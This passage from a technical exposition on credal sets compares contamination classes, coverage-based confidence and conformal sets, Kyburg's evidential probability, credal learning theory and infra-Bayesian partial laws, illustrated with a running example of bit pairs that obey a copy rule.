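Sensitivity analysis partly avoids the problem, because the analyst raises ε until the conclusion changes instead of defending one value. With a base prior of 0.5 for the copy rule, the lower posterior probability after ten matches stays above 0.95 until ε reaches about 0.96, so the exact value of ε hardly matters. With a base prior of 0.001, the posterior probability is only about 0.51 even without contamination.

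In Pericchi's account, each prior in a sensitivity analysis should be reasonable by itself. The other approach judges the set as a whole, and he describes the result as "a reasonable class of priors and not a class of reasonable priors". A prior that puts a tenth of its probability on one value chosen after seeing the data is hard to defend by itself, but when the set is judged as a whole, it is a problem only if it produces unreasonable bounds. The IDM also needs to be judged as a whole, because its extreme priors give a single category a probability close to one.

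When the doubt concerns the source, ε is an assumed share of bad data or the probability that the source is unreliable. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, consider the case where the training data are clean but the data are contaminated once the system is in use. The training data then contain no information about the true ε, so Chen and colleagues treat ε as the amount of contamination to protect against and choose it by testing different values on held-out data.

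### When the worst case is infinite

Losses are bounded in the examples with bits and coloured balls, but they may not be for a shop that must order stock before it knows the demand. If each unit of unmet demand costs $8 and q can put all its probability on a demand of any size, the worst-case expected cost is infinite for every order, even with ε = 0.001. The maximin rule then ranks all orders equally, whether sensible or foolish.

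Chen and colleagues deal with this by confining the contamination to a bounded region that they call the bulk. They use one part of the data to choose the region's shape, for example an ellipsoid around the mean, and a separate part to set its size. They enlarge the region until they can guarantee, with confidence 1 − δ, that it contains at least 1 − γ of the clean distribution. Like coverage, this guarantee applies to the procedure. With δ and γ both set to 0.05, the second part alone must contain at least 738 observations, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such requirements can be restrictive.

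They then choose the decision that minimises

  (1 − ε) × average loss in the bulk + ε × largest loss in the bulk,

where the average comes from the best guess, restricted to the bulk. A separate bound covers losses outside the bulk, on the assumption that extreme losses are not too common. However, this bound depends on the true ε and on where the contamination falls, neither of which the training data can reveal. The bulk method therefore makes the optimisation finite without providing a known limit on the loss in use.

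They tested the method on three problems:

- **Stock orders.** The simulated shop sold five items with heavy-tailed demand, and 0, 10 or 20 per cent of the test cases contained surges. With surges, the method gave the best trade-off between the average cost and its variability. Without them, large values of ε were too cautious, although the best value performed about as well as the best competing methods.
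- **House prices.** The models learned from the eastern half of the California data and predicted prices in the westernmost fifth. The average error was about $107,000, compared with $123,000 for the best competitor, and the average over the worst 2 per cent of errors was also about 10 per cent lower.
- **Online comments.** Here they contaminated a whole credal set, which contained all mixtures of 16 groups of comments. Accuracy in the worst group was 51.6 per cent, compared with 45.6 per cent without the contamination and 2.2 per cent for ordinary training. Ordinary training had the highest overall accuracy, at 89.1 per cent against 82.8.

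Only the shop problem had a known share of contamination. The move from eastern to western California is a change of population, and nobody knows whether it fits the formula for any particular ε. The results are good evidence that this kind of caution can work, but they don't show that the chosen ε measures anything about western California.

### Contaminating the prior and the likelihood together

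*Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent in Contaminated Bayesian Random Features* (Caprio, Papagiannouli and colleagues, 2026) allows for error in both the prior and the likelihood. A random-features model passes its inputs through many randomly chosen functions and learns only the weights on their outputs. The standard Bayesian version puts a normal prior on those weights and assumes normally distributed noise. The paper contaminates the prior by ε and the likelihood by a second amount, η.

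Caprio and colleagues prove that the lower density of a new response is at most 1 − η times the density under the standard model. So if η = 0.1, no bounded interval can have a lower probability of 0.95, because the contamination can always fall outside it. For a target of 0.90 with η = 0.05, they recommend the standard model's interval at level 0.90/0.95, or about 94.7 per cent, and present it as large enough to contain the region they want. But their inequality shows only that this interval's lower probability is at most 0.90, so the interval can be too short to reach the target.

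Their other result concerns double descent, in which a model's error peaks when the number of features is close to the number of training examples, then falls as more features are added. They show that their bounds on the predictive variance peak at the same place as the standard model's variance. The result covers only the bounds, so the true lower and upper variances could peak elsewhere.

In a simulation, they added a large fixed amount to a random share of the training labels. As the share rose, the peak in test error grew much higher but stayed in the same place. This supports the prediction for this kind of corruption, but the simulation measured only average error, so it does not test the predictive intervals.

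### The commitments in p0 and ε

Every member of the class gives each event at least 1 − ε times its probability under p0. Choosing p0 therefore means trusting most of what it implies, including any independence it assumes between observations. If the bits in the running example are independent under p0 and each has a 0.6 chance of being 1, a matching pair has probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. With ε = 0.1 for the whole pair, the probability of a match lies between 0.47 and 0.57, so the copy rule is outside the set.

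In a contamination class, every event that is neither logically certain nor logically impossible gets an interval of width ε, and so the same amount of doubt. Suppose p0 instead gives 11 a probability of 0.6 and 00 a probability of 0.4. With ε = 0.1, the probability that the first bit is a 1 lies between 0.54 and 0.64, and the probability that the bits match lies between 0.9 and 1. An agent that holds the copy rule is certain that the bits match but has no opinion about the first bit. To let the probability of a 1 range from 0 to 1, the analyst would have to set ε to 1, and then the probability of a match would also range from 0 to 1. No choice of p0 and ε therefore produces the set of distributions that obey the copy rule.

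## Building the set from a coverage guarantee: confidence-style sets

A confidence-style set needs neither a prior nor a best guess. The analyst decides how often the method may fail and then makes the set large enough to fail no more often than that, whatever the true distribution is. The statistician Jerzy Neyman developed the theory for intervals in the 1930s, and it extends to sets of distributions. The recipe has four steps:

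1. Choose a sampling model, for example that the pairs are i.i.d. draws from an unknown distribution P.
2. Choose an error rate α, often 0.05.
3. Choose a rule that turns every possible data set D into a region C(D) such that, for every P that the sampling model allows,

  Pr_P(C(D) contains P) ≥ 1 − α.

4. Apply the rule to the observed data and use the region as the credal set, taking its closed convex hull if necessary.

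The probability in step 3 is the coverage, with P fixed and the data random. Taking the hull only adds distributions, so it can't reduce the coverage.

### The ten pairs at 95 per cent

Six of the ten pairs began with a 1. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the standard results that Cuzzolin (2024) reviews in *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty*, limits how far an average of independent, bounded observations is likely to be from its expected value. For n bits, the average exceeds its expected value by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²), and the same limit applies to falling short. Setting the sum of the two limits to 0.05 gives

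  ε = √(ln 40 / 2n).

This is 0.43 for ten pairs, so the interval for the probability that the first bit is a 1 is 0.6 ± 0.43, or 0.17 to 1 after removing values above 1. After 1,000 pairs with the same frequency, the interval is 0.6 ± 0.043.

After 1,000 pairs, the IDM's interval for the next first bit would be much narrower than the confidence interval, with a width of 0.002 if s = 2. Each prior in the IDM gives a single prediction by averaging over the possible values of the chance. The IDM's interval shows only how much those predictions differ, whereas the confidence interval has to contain the chance itself.

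For copying, we can calculate the bound exactly. If the pairs match with probability p, ten matches in a row have probability p^10. This is 0.028 when p = 0.7, and it is below 0.05 for every p below 0.05^(1/10), or 0.741. Rejecting those values leaves an interval from 0.741 to 1. Hoeffding's inequality would give a lower bound of only 0.61, because it doesn't account for averages varying less when the true probability is close to 0 or 1.

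A region for the whole distribution over 11, 00, 01 and 10 needs a measure of distance. The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, and it can't exceed 2. Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*, restate a result from 2003 by Tsachy Weissman and colleagues. With K categories, the true distribution lies within an L1 distance of

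  √(2 ln((2^K − 2)/α) / n)

of the observed frequencies, with probability at least 1 − α. For four categories, this radius is about 1.06 after ten pairs and 0.11 after 1,000.

The term 2^K − 2 is the number of events that are neither impossible nor certain, which is 14 here. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of these events at once gives the formula. The probability of any event can differ from its observed frequency by up to half the radius, so the lower probability of copying is 0.47 after ten matching pairs and 0.95 after 1,000.

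Using more categories makes the region larger. If the analyst cuts the twenty bits into five blocks of four, there are 16 categories and the radius is 2.37, so the region contains every distribution. Qian and colleagues show that some growth with the number of categories is unavoidable, and they question a bound published in 2017 that does not grow.

### Before the data and after them

The 95 per cent describes the method before the data arrive, not the probability that the finished region contains the truth. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call confusing the two the fundamental confidence fallacy. They quote Neyman, who asked whether an already calculated interval contains the true value with the stated probability and replied that the answer is "obviously in the negative". According to the review *Inferences of p-values,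 statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, even people with long experience commonly misunderstand confidence intervals.

Morey and colleagues illustrate the point with a deliberately useless method for estimating a mean from two observations. If the first observation is larger than the second, the interval contains all numbers. Otherwise it is empty. The method has 50 per cent coverage, but anyone who has seen the data knows for certain whether the interval contains the mean.

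The exact bound for copying is far more sensible, but the same gap can appear. After ten matches, someone who started with a probability of 0.001 for the copy rule and 0.999 for a fair coin still assigns a 49 per cent chance to the true probability of a match being 0.5, well below the bound of 0.741. This does not contradict the guarantee, since a fair coin produces ten matches only once in 1,024 attempts.

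The width of an interval is also an unreliable guide to how much someone knows. In another of their examples, two researchers each analyse a different half of a group of 50 participants. One gets 52 ± 2 and the other 53 ± 4. The average of all 50 participants is 52.5, so the two estimates deserve equal weight, even though the first interval is half as wide.

Neyman advised us to "behave as if we actually knew" that the interval contains the true value, without forming a belief about it. Using the region as a credal set follows this advice. If the region contains the true distribution, the worst-case expectation of any bet is no higher than its true expectation. So before the data arrive, the probability is at least 95 per cent that a maximin agent will not overvalue any bet, but the credal set does not represent the chance of up to 5 per cent that the region misses the true distribution.

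### Kyburg's evidential probability

The philosopher Henry Kyburg thought that frequencies could justify a probability even after the data have been observed. In his theory of evidential probability, the probability of a single case comes from a reference class, a group that includes the case and whose frequencies are at least roughly known. If between 70 and 80 per cent of the balls in an urn are black and nothing else is known about the next ball drawn, the probability that it is black is the interval from 0.7 to 0.8.

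The frequency usually must be estimated from a sample. Most large samples resemble the class they come from, so if there is no sign that a sample is unusual, Kyburg allows one to accept that the frequency lies in an interval around the observed one. At the 95 per cent level, one can accept from the ten pairs that at least 74.1 per cent of the source's pairs match. The eleventh pair then matches with a probability between 0.741 and 1. *Making decisions with evidential probability and objective Bayesian calibration inductive logics* (De Pretis, Peden and Radzvilas, 2024) uses exact intervals in this way for simulated agents who bet on coin tosses.

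This approach also explains what is wrong with the useless method above. The observed sample belongs to the class of all samples, half of which give an interval that contains the mean. But it may also belong to the class of samples whose first observation is larger, all of which give such an interval. Kyburg prefers the more specific class when the frequencies in the two classes conflict.

Every case belongs to many classes, and choosing among them is the reference-class problem. Suppose the eleventh pair begins with a 0. All four earlier pairs that began with a 0 were matches, but those four alone give a lower bound of only 0.47. The interval from all ten pairs lies inside this wider one, so the two do not conflict, and Kyburg's rules keep the narrower interval. The IDM with four categories did not use evidence from the other pairs in this way.

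When intervals from different classes conflict, the one from the more specific class applies. Suppose 600 of 1,000 first bits were ones, but among the 100 that came just after a 00, 90 were ones. The exact 95 per cent intervals are 0.57 to 0.63 and 0.82 to 0.95. If the latest pair was a 00, the second interval applies. Choosing is harder when two classes overlap but neither contains the other, such as pairs that follow a 00 and pairs that arrive at night. If there are too few data on pairs that do both, later versions of the theory use an interval that covers both intervals. The theory must also restrict what counts as a class, because one can always describe a class that includes the next pair and has almost any frequency.

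### Learning from several sources

*Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that new data come from the same distribution as the old. It starts with several training sets, each from its own distribution, and builds a credal set meant to contain the distribution of the next data set. One method fits a distribution to each training set, contaminates each fit by its own ε and takes the convex hull of the results.

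This method can distinguish features that vary from features that do not, which a single contamination class can't. Suppose 90 per cent of the first bits were ones on one day and 10 per cent on another, but all pairs matched on both days. In the hull of the two fitted distributions, the probability that the first bit is 1 ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, and the probability of a match stays at 1. Contaminating each fit by 0.1 changes these ranges to 0.09 to 0.91 and 0.9 to 1. The resulting set resembles the one built from the copy rule, although it still depends on the assumption that the two days are typical of what a source can do.

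Another of their methods sets each outcome's lower probability to its lowest observed frequency, ignoring zeros. In their example, one data set consists of three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and the other of six 5s and two 6s. The lower probability of a 4 is 1/3, and the other bounds make its upper probability 1/3 as well, so the set excludes the frequencies of the second data set, which contains no 4s. Ignoring zeros keeps the method from disregarding outcomes that only one source produced, but here it also requires every source to produce them.

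The theory's guarantees concern a classifier's error rate. In the simplest case, there are finitely many classifiers, one of them makes no errors, and the learner picks the one with the fewest errors on n observations from some distribution in the set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of the chosen classifier is then at most

  (ln(number of classifiers) + ln(1/δ)) / n,

and Caprio, Sultana and colleagues derive a tighter bound from the extreme members of the set. If the classifier is then used under a different member, the bound increases by the set's diameter, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that any two members give to the same event.

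In the two-day example, the diameter is 0.8, so the bound allows an error rate of more than 80 per cent. Yet a classifier that predicts the second bit by repeating the first makes no errors on either day. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) criticises the theory for this, because a single diameter combines changes in the inputs with uncertainty about the labels, and the two call for different remedies. The paper's alternative keeps them separate.

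All these bounds assume that the next distribution belongs to the credal set. Caprio, Sultana and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation and leave a coverage guarantee for future work. Cuzzolin finds that the usual proof fails if some classifier is perfect under one member of the set but the training data come from another.

### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction provides coverage assuming only exchangeability. Each case gets a score for how unusual it is. If n past cases and a new one are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1. It is therefore among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1).

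Leonardo Cella and Ryan Martin turned this into a credal set, as Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*. The p-value of a possible outcome is the share of the n + 1 cases that would be at least as strange as the new case if that outcome occurred. The upper probability of an event is the largest p-value of any outcome in it, provided at least one outcome has a p-value of 1.

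Suppose we call a pair strange if its type is rare among the eleven pairs. If the eleventh pair were 01, it would be the only pair of its type, so 01 has a p-value of 1/11, and so does 10. The p-value is 5/11 for 00 and 1 for 11. The upper probability of a mismatch is therefore 1/11 and the lower probability of copying is 10/11, the same as in the IDM with s = 1.

The guarantee is about the next outcome. Before any data arrive, the probability that the eleventh pair will have a p-value of 1/11 or less is at most 1/11. *Conformal Prediction Regions are Imprecise Highest Density Regions* (2025) proves that this credal set yields the usual conformal prediction region, with the same guarantee.

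Covering the true distribution requires data in which each case comes with a distribution instead of a single label. In the ChaosNLI data set, for example, 100 people judged whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, train a model on some of these cases and measure how far its predictions are from the true distributions on others, the calibration cases. With 500 calibration cases and an error rate of 0.1, they take the 451st smallest distance. The credal set for a new case contains every distribution closer to the model's prediction than this distance. At an error rate of 0.05, the method needs at least 19 calibration cases; with fewer, the set contains every distribution.

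In tests by Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, the average coverage matched or exceeded the target. However, the theorem covers the distribution of votes, and the votes of 100 people only approximate the true distribution. To extend the theorem to the true distribution, the researchers must assume a limit on the noise, and they have no general way to choose that limit.

Caprio, Stutz and colleagues use a score that makes the region closed and convex automatically. They also calculate that if the region misses the true distribution at most 5 per cent of the time, the probability that a given event has an upper probability of 0.05 or less and still happens is at most 0.0975. If the region never missed, the bound would be 0.05. They add that such guarantees mean nothing to those who, like Walley, treat probabilities as an agent's own assessments, because on that view there is no true distribution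 to cover.

Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested conformal credal sets on images with ten possible labels. With error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the sets contained the true distribution for 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the images. From each credal set, they derived the smallest set of labels that has a probability of at least 0.9 under every distribution in the credal set. These label sets contained 6.55 labels on average with an error rate of 0.1, but only 1.72 with an error rate of 0.2, so raising coverage from 80 to 90 per cent made them almost four times as large.

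They also tested a popular method that takes the convex hull of several neural networks' predictions and has no guarantee. Its label sets had a true probability of at least 0.9 for only 52 per cent of the images, and for 33 per cent of the cases in a medical data set. After calibration on cases with known distributions, the figures rose to 90 and 94 per cent.

Conformal coverage is an average over cases, so it can hide failures on particular kinds of case. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a software package and benchmark, compared four conformal methods for predicting labels on three data sets. With a target of 90 per cent, average coverage was between 86 and 92 per cent, but the methods reached the target on only 61 to 81 per cent of individual inputs. The guarantee in *CREDO* (2026), which calibrates credal sets for numerical predictions, is also an average over inputs.

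### What the data do not settle

These guarantees depend on a stable source or, for conformal methods, a stable mix of cases. Suppose the first bits are independent, but the probability of a 1 is 0.9 for the first 500 pairs and 0.3 for the next 500. Hoeffding's inequality holds for independent observations even if their distributions differ, so the interval still covers the average probability, 0.6, at least 95 per cent of the time. But if the probability stays at 0.3 for the next pair, it is far outside an interval like 0.6 ± 0.043. The copy rule allows the source to change in this way.

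The analyst also chooses the error rate α. Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 reduces the exact lower bound for copying from 0.741 to 0.631. With α = 0, no amount of data would exclude any probability above zero.

Even with both of these fixed, the data are compatible with many regions. When Neyman presented his theory, the statistician Ronald Fisher objected to what he called the "loss of uniqueness in the result", as Morey and colleagues recount. All the methods in this table have at least 95 per cent coverage:

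| Method | Lower probability of copying, 10 matches in 10 | Lower probability of copying, 1,000 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, one-sided | 0.741 | 0.997 |
| Exact, two-sided | 0.692 | 0.996 |
| Hoeffding, one-sided | 0.613 | 0.961 |
| L1 region, four categories | 0.469 | 0.947 |

Better inequalities can shrink some of these regions. For instance, *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution* (2018) tightens the L1 bounds. But *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) notes that machine learning has no consensus on how to construct credal sets.

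The guarantee applies to a rule fixed in advance, so analysts can't choose the highest number in the table after looking at the data. The bound of 0.741 is valid if the analyst planned to test for copying. An analyst who noticed the matches only afterwards could have noticed any of the 14 events, and dividing the error rate among them lowers the exact bound to 0.569 for the same ten pairs.

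## Building the set from a partial law: infra-Bayesian hypotheses

A partial law turns the copy rule itself into a credal set, without using counts, a best guess or an error rate. The recipe has three steps:

1. State a regularity, such as "the second bit of every pair repeats the first".
2. Collect every distribution over whole sequences of observations that satisfies it.
3. Check that the collection is nonempty, closed and convex.

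In the 2017 paper on forecasting, Kosoy calls such a set an incomplete model. Each member is a distribution over the entire sequence, not just the next observation, so it fully describes one way the bits could arise, including any dependence between distant pairs.

Many regularities pass step 3 because they constrain an expected value (E_P[g] = c or E_P[g] ≥ c). The expected value under a mixture is a weighted average of the expected values under its members, so a mixture of distributions that satisfy the constraint also satisfies it. If g depends on only finitely many bits, the collection of distributions that satisfy the constraint is also closed. A law can combine any number of such constraints because an intersection of closed convex sets is closed and convex, but the intersection is empty if the constraints contradict each other.

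Conditional probabilities may look like an exception because they are ratios. But one can rewrite the condition "B has probability q given A" as

  P(A and B) − q P(A) = 0,

which again limits an expected value. If A has probability zero, the equation holds automatically, so a distribution under which A never happens can't break a law about what follows A. Kusum uses the same device for laws that set bounds l and u on the probability of a 1 after each history h:

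  l(h) P(h) ≤ P(h followed by 1) ≤ u(h) P(h).

### The copy rule as a set

Kosoy builds one family of laws by choosing some times and fixing the symbol's distribution at each one, given everything that came before. At all other times, the symbol can have any distribution. For the copy rule, the chosen times are the even positions, counting from 1, which hold the second bits of the pairs. The fixed distribution gives probability 1 to the preceding bit. In terms of Kusum's bounds, l and u both equal the preceding bit at even positions, while l is 0 and u is 1 at odd positions.

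For one pair, the set contains every distribution over 00 and 11. For two pairs, it contains every distribution over 0000, 0011, 1100 and 1111. In general, the rule permits 2^n of the 4^n possible sequences of n pairs, and the set contains every distribution over the permitted sequences.

The set passes step 3 because if P and Q both give mismatches probability zero, so does any mixture of them and any limit of such distributions. The set guarantees a match while leaving the first bit unconstrained, which no contamination class can do.

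The fixed distributions can also leave room for chance. In Kosoy's thesis on bandits, a doctor treats a patient who may have symptoms A, B and C. Studies give the probability of A under each treatment, and the probability of C for each combination of A and B, up to some constants that differ between patients. Symptom B is poorly understood, so the law leaves it free. To see what the free part does to the rest, suppose that A has probability 0.2 and that C has these probabilities:

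| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| With A | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If B never occurs, the probability of C is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14. If B always occurs, it is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54. The law therefore restricts the probability of C to between 0.14 and 0.54 without limiting B.

### Odd numbers and noisy sensors

A law can apply to every observation without fully predicting any of them. In one of Kosoy's examples, the symbols are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the next symbol must be odd, so the probabilities of 1 and 3 must add up to 1 but are otherwise unconstrained. Kosoy compares such laws to "sleeping experts", a term from online learning for forecasters who make predictions at some times and abstain at others. The copy rule fits this description if one only wants to predict the next bit, but the odd-number law doesn't, because it restricts every symbol and never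 fixes a complete distribution.

Kosoy and Pathak mention related kinds of hypotheses in classification. Some can output "don't know", and others output a set of acceptable labels instead of a single label.

Another of Kosoy's laws has three symbols, 0, 1 and 2, each of which must have a probability of at least 0.1 at every step. This would describe a noisy sensor that usually reports the real state of some process but, with probability 0.3, outputs a symbol chosen uniformly at random. The random outputs alone give each symbol a probability of 0.3/3 = 0.1. If the real state is i with probability q_i, the sensor outputs i with probability

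  p_i = 0.1 + 0.7 q_i.

Conversely, any distribution p that gives each symbol at least 0.1 can be produced by some distribution q of the real state. Setting q_i = (p_i − 0.1)/0.7 works, because these numbers are nonnegative and add up to 1.

The formula also defines a contamination class in which p0 is the uniform distribution and ε = 0.7. The probability of each symbol ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Counts can produce the same set. If each symbol has appeared once, the IDM with s = 7 gives each a lower probability of 1/10 and an upper probability of 8/10.

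We therefore can't tell where a set came from by its shape. An engineer who knows the sensor's fault rate may have no opinion about the real state, and uses the uniform distribution only to describe the faults. Someone who contaminates a best guess believes, to some extent, that the symbols are equally likely. An IDM user has three observations and a very cautious choice of s.

The sensor law matches a contamination class for only one observation at a time. Over two observations, the sensor law gives two zeros in a row a probability between 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A contamination class that gives each of the nine possible pairs a probability of at least 0.01 has ε = 0.91, so its upper probability for two zeros is 0.92. This class also contains distributions under which the first symbol is 0 with probability 0.03, which the sensor law forbids.

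The law also permits processes that react to the sensor's output, which an ordinary noisy sensor could not produce. Suppose the first reading is 0 with probability 0.8. This is possible only if the real state is certain to be 0, so any other reading is a fault. An ordinary process would continue the same way whether or not the fault occurred, but the law lets the distribution of the second reading depend on the first.

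Kosoy and Pathak mention the set of σ-smooth distributions, which is defined by upper bounds on probabilities. A distribution is σ-smooth if it gives no outcome more than 1/σ times its probability under a fixed base distribution. With a uniform base over three symbols and σ = 5/12, no symbol can have a probability above 0.8. The sensor law has the same upper bounds, but the smooth set is larger. For example, the smooth set contains the distribution that gives the three symbols probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, which the sensor law excludes.

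### Markov laws and what the hull adds

Whether a law about a Markov chain, whose next state depends only on its current one, survives mixing depends on how one words it.

Consider the law "the next state's distribution lies in a convex set K(current state), whatever the past". If P and Q obey this law, so does any mixture of them with weights θ and 1 − θ. After a history h, the mixture's distribution for the next state is a weighted average of those under P and Q, with weights proportional to θP(h) and (1 − θ)Q(h). Both distributions lie in K(current state), which is convex, so their average does too. The weights can depend on the whole history, so the mixture may not be a Markov chain, but it still obeys the law. Kosoy uses the same weighted average to prove that conditioning on a history preserves convexity.

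The law "the source is some Markov chain" does not survive mixing. A coin is a very simple Markov chain, since the next toss does not even depend on the current one. Let one coin produce a 1 with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.9, and choose between them at random. The sequence 11 has probability 0.01 under the first coin and 0.81 under the second. After 11, the next bit is therefore a 1 with probability

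  (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.9) / (0.01 + 0.81) ≈ 0.89.

The sequence 01 has probability 0.09 under both coins, so it favours neither, and the next bit is 1 with probability 0.5. The current state is 1 in both cases, but the predictions differ, so the mixture is not a Markov chain.

Taking the convex hull adds every process that chooses a chain at random at the start and then keeps it. For coins, de Finetti's theorem shows that the closed convex hull is exactly the set of exchangeable distributions over infinite sequences. So an analyst who starts with "one coin of unknown bias" and takes the closed hull ends up with exchangeability, which is all that the second version of the IDM assumes.

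The hull does not add processes that change coins along the way. To include them, we would need the stepwise law, under which the probability of a 1 is between 0.1 and 0.9 after every history. This law permits a source that gives probability 0.9 to whichever bit differs from the last one. If the first bit is 0 with probability 0.9, this source produces 0101010101 with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Any mixture of coins with biases between 0.1 and 0.9 produces this sequence with probability at most 0.5^10, or about 0.001.

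Taking the hull never changes a worst-case expectation, but replacing a stable source with stepwise limits can change it. For example, a bet that pays $100 unless the next ten bits are 0101010101 has a worst-case expectation of $99.90 under the mixtures of coins and about $65 under the stepwise law.

### Laws for agents that act

An agent's observations may depend on its actions. An environment gives the distribution of the next observation given each history and action, and a policy gives the agent's action given each history. Together they determine one distribution over complete histories of actions and observations.

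A crisp causal law is a function from policies to credal sets, built from a set of environments. It maps each policy to the closed convex hull of the distributions that the policy would produce in those environments. The law is "crisp" because its values are ordinary credal sets. Infra-Bayesianism also has more general objects, with extra terms that keep an agent's later choices consistent with its original plan. The law is "causal" because the agent influences what happens only through its actions, as in ordinary environments.

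Appel and Kosoy's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) treats this function as more fundamental than the set of environments, because adding an environment to the set can leave the credal set for every policy unchanged. For example, suppose an agent must go left or right once and does not randomise. In one environment both directions give a reward, and in another neither does. Add an environment in which only left gives a reward. Going left could already give a reward or not, and so could going right, so the credal set for each policy stays the same.

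A law can also cover only some of the actions. Appel and Kosoy describe a class of laws that recommend one action for each state and time step. Any other action may lead to any reward between 0 and 1 and to any next state. For the recommended action, the law requires

  E[r + f(next state)] ≥ c,

where r is the immediate reward, c is a number between 0 and 1, and f gives each state a value between 0 and 1. Suppose that a delivery robot's charging station has the value 0.5, all other places have the value 0, and c = 0.6. If the recommended action is certain to take the robot to the station, its expected immediate reward must be at least 0.1. If the action never takes it there, the expected reward must be at least 0.6. An agent with this law has a minimum expectation for one way of acting and no model of the alternatives.

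Robust bandits are a simpler case, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and its choices leave no lasting state that it could observe. A hypothesis assigns a credal set to each arm. In Kosoy and Pathak's linear version, the credal set for arm x contains every distribution whose mean outcome y satisfies

  Cy + Bx + d = 0.

The hypothesis consists of the matrices C and B and the vector d. In Kosoy's traffic example, let y_1 and y_2 be the expected numbers of trips to the beach and the cinema, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If they must sum to 0.7, then C is the row (1 1), B is 0 and d is −0.7. If longer green lights encouraged people to travel, the law could instead be y_1 + y_2 − 0.2x − 0.7 = 0, where x is the length of the green light.

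Laws of this kind constrain only the mean. A mean of 0.5 is compatible with an outcome that is always 0.5 and with one that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. But Kosoy shows that one can express further constraints by adding quantities to the outcome. For example, if the outcome includes both r and r², fixing their means also fixes the variance of r.

The same method works for outcomes that are not numbers. We can represent a pair of bits by four numbers, with a 1 for the pair that occurred and a 0 for each of the other three. The means are then the probabilities of the four pairs, and the copy rule requires the probabilities of 01 and 10 to be 0. A law that fixes a conditional probability, P(B | A) = q, can also be written this way, as P(A and B) − q P(A) = 0.

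The sensor law does not fit this format because it consists of inequalities. Kosoy uses only equations because they make it much easier to prove limits on a learner's regret. In Kosoy and Pathak's setting, the possible outcomes form a ball, and they also exclude equations whose solutions barely touch it. For example, if the ball is a disc of radius 1 and the law is a horizontal line at height 0.99, the permitted outcomes form a segment about 0.28 long. A line 0.02 higher would miss the disc, so a tiny error in estimating the law could leave no permitted outcomes.

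### Why the rest stays arbitrary

A Bayesian could accept the copy rule and add a prior for the first bits. Treating them as tosses of a fair coin implies strong opinions about long sequences, even though it sounds noncommittal. Under this prior, the probability that 1,000 first bits contain between 400 and 600 ones is more than 0.999999, while the lower probability of this event under the copy rule alone is 0.

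Kosoy's main objection to such priors is computational. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Kosoy points out that every prior makes definite predictions about the free bits, and averaging several priors only produces another prior. An agent with limited computing power can use only distributions it can compute, so the agent is certain that the free bits come from a source simple enough for it to compute. Kosoy calls this a "dogmatic belief". A partial law can give a simple rule for the second bits even if no computer could produce the first bits.

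The free bits don't have to be very complex to fall outside an agent's prior. Suppose each first bit is the one the agent considered less likely, or 0 in a tie. The agent then gave each of these bits a probability of at most 1/2, and the first n pairs together a probability of at most 2^(−n). If its prior had given the true source a positive weight w, the probability of the data could never have fallen below w, because this source produces the observed bits with certainty. But 2^(−n) falls below any positive w for large enough n. The prior therefore gave the true source no weight, although anyone able to run the agent's program could compute the bits.

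An agent that is part of the world it models is always in a position like this, so Diffractor and Vanessa assume only that the environment has "some easy-to-compute properties".

A prior that excludes the truth may still predict the second bits well. It fails when evidence about the first bits outweighs the evidence about the second. Suppose that an agent starts with equal confidence in two hypotheses:

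- **Coin and copy.** The first bits are tosses of a fair coin, and the second bits always repeat them.
- **Pattern without copy.** Each first bit follows a certain pattern with probability 0.9, and each second bit repeats the first with probability 0.6.

If all the first bits follow the pattern and all the pairs match, each pair has probability 0.5 under the coin hypothesis and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 under the pattern hypothesis. After 100 pairs, the likelihood ratio is about 2,200 to 1 in favour of the pattern hypothesis. The agent then gives the next match a probability of about 0.6, even though the copy rule has never failed. A hypothesis that combined the pattern with copying would solve the problem, but the agent would need one for every pattern that the first bits might follow. Judging the copy rule by the second bits alone avoids the need for these combined hypotheses.

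Some predictors that use a single distribution avoid these difficulties. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method that combines the predictions of all computer programs and gives shorter programs more weight. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Marcus Hutter listed as an open problem whether it could predict the bits repeated under the copy rule when the rest of the sequence was incomputable. He remarked that any child would soon predict them.

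Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, found that the answer depends on whether one rescales the predicted probabilities. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 add up to less than 1. Without rescaling, the predicted probability of the repeated bit does not converge to 1 for some sequences that obey the copy rule. If one rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1, the prediction converges for the copy rule and for any other computable pattern, whatever the remaining bits are.

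However, the convergence can be slow. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) prove in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* that the errors on the repeated bits can add up to infinity, although their total is finite when the whole sequence is computable.

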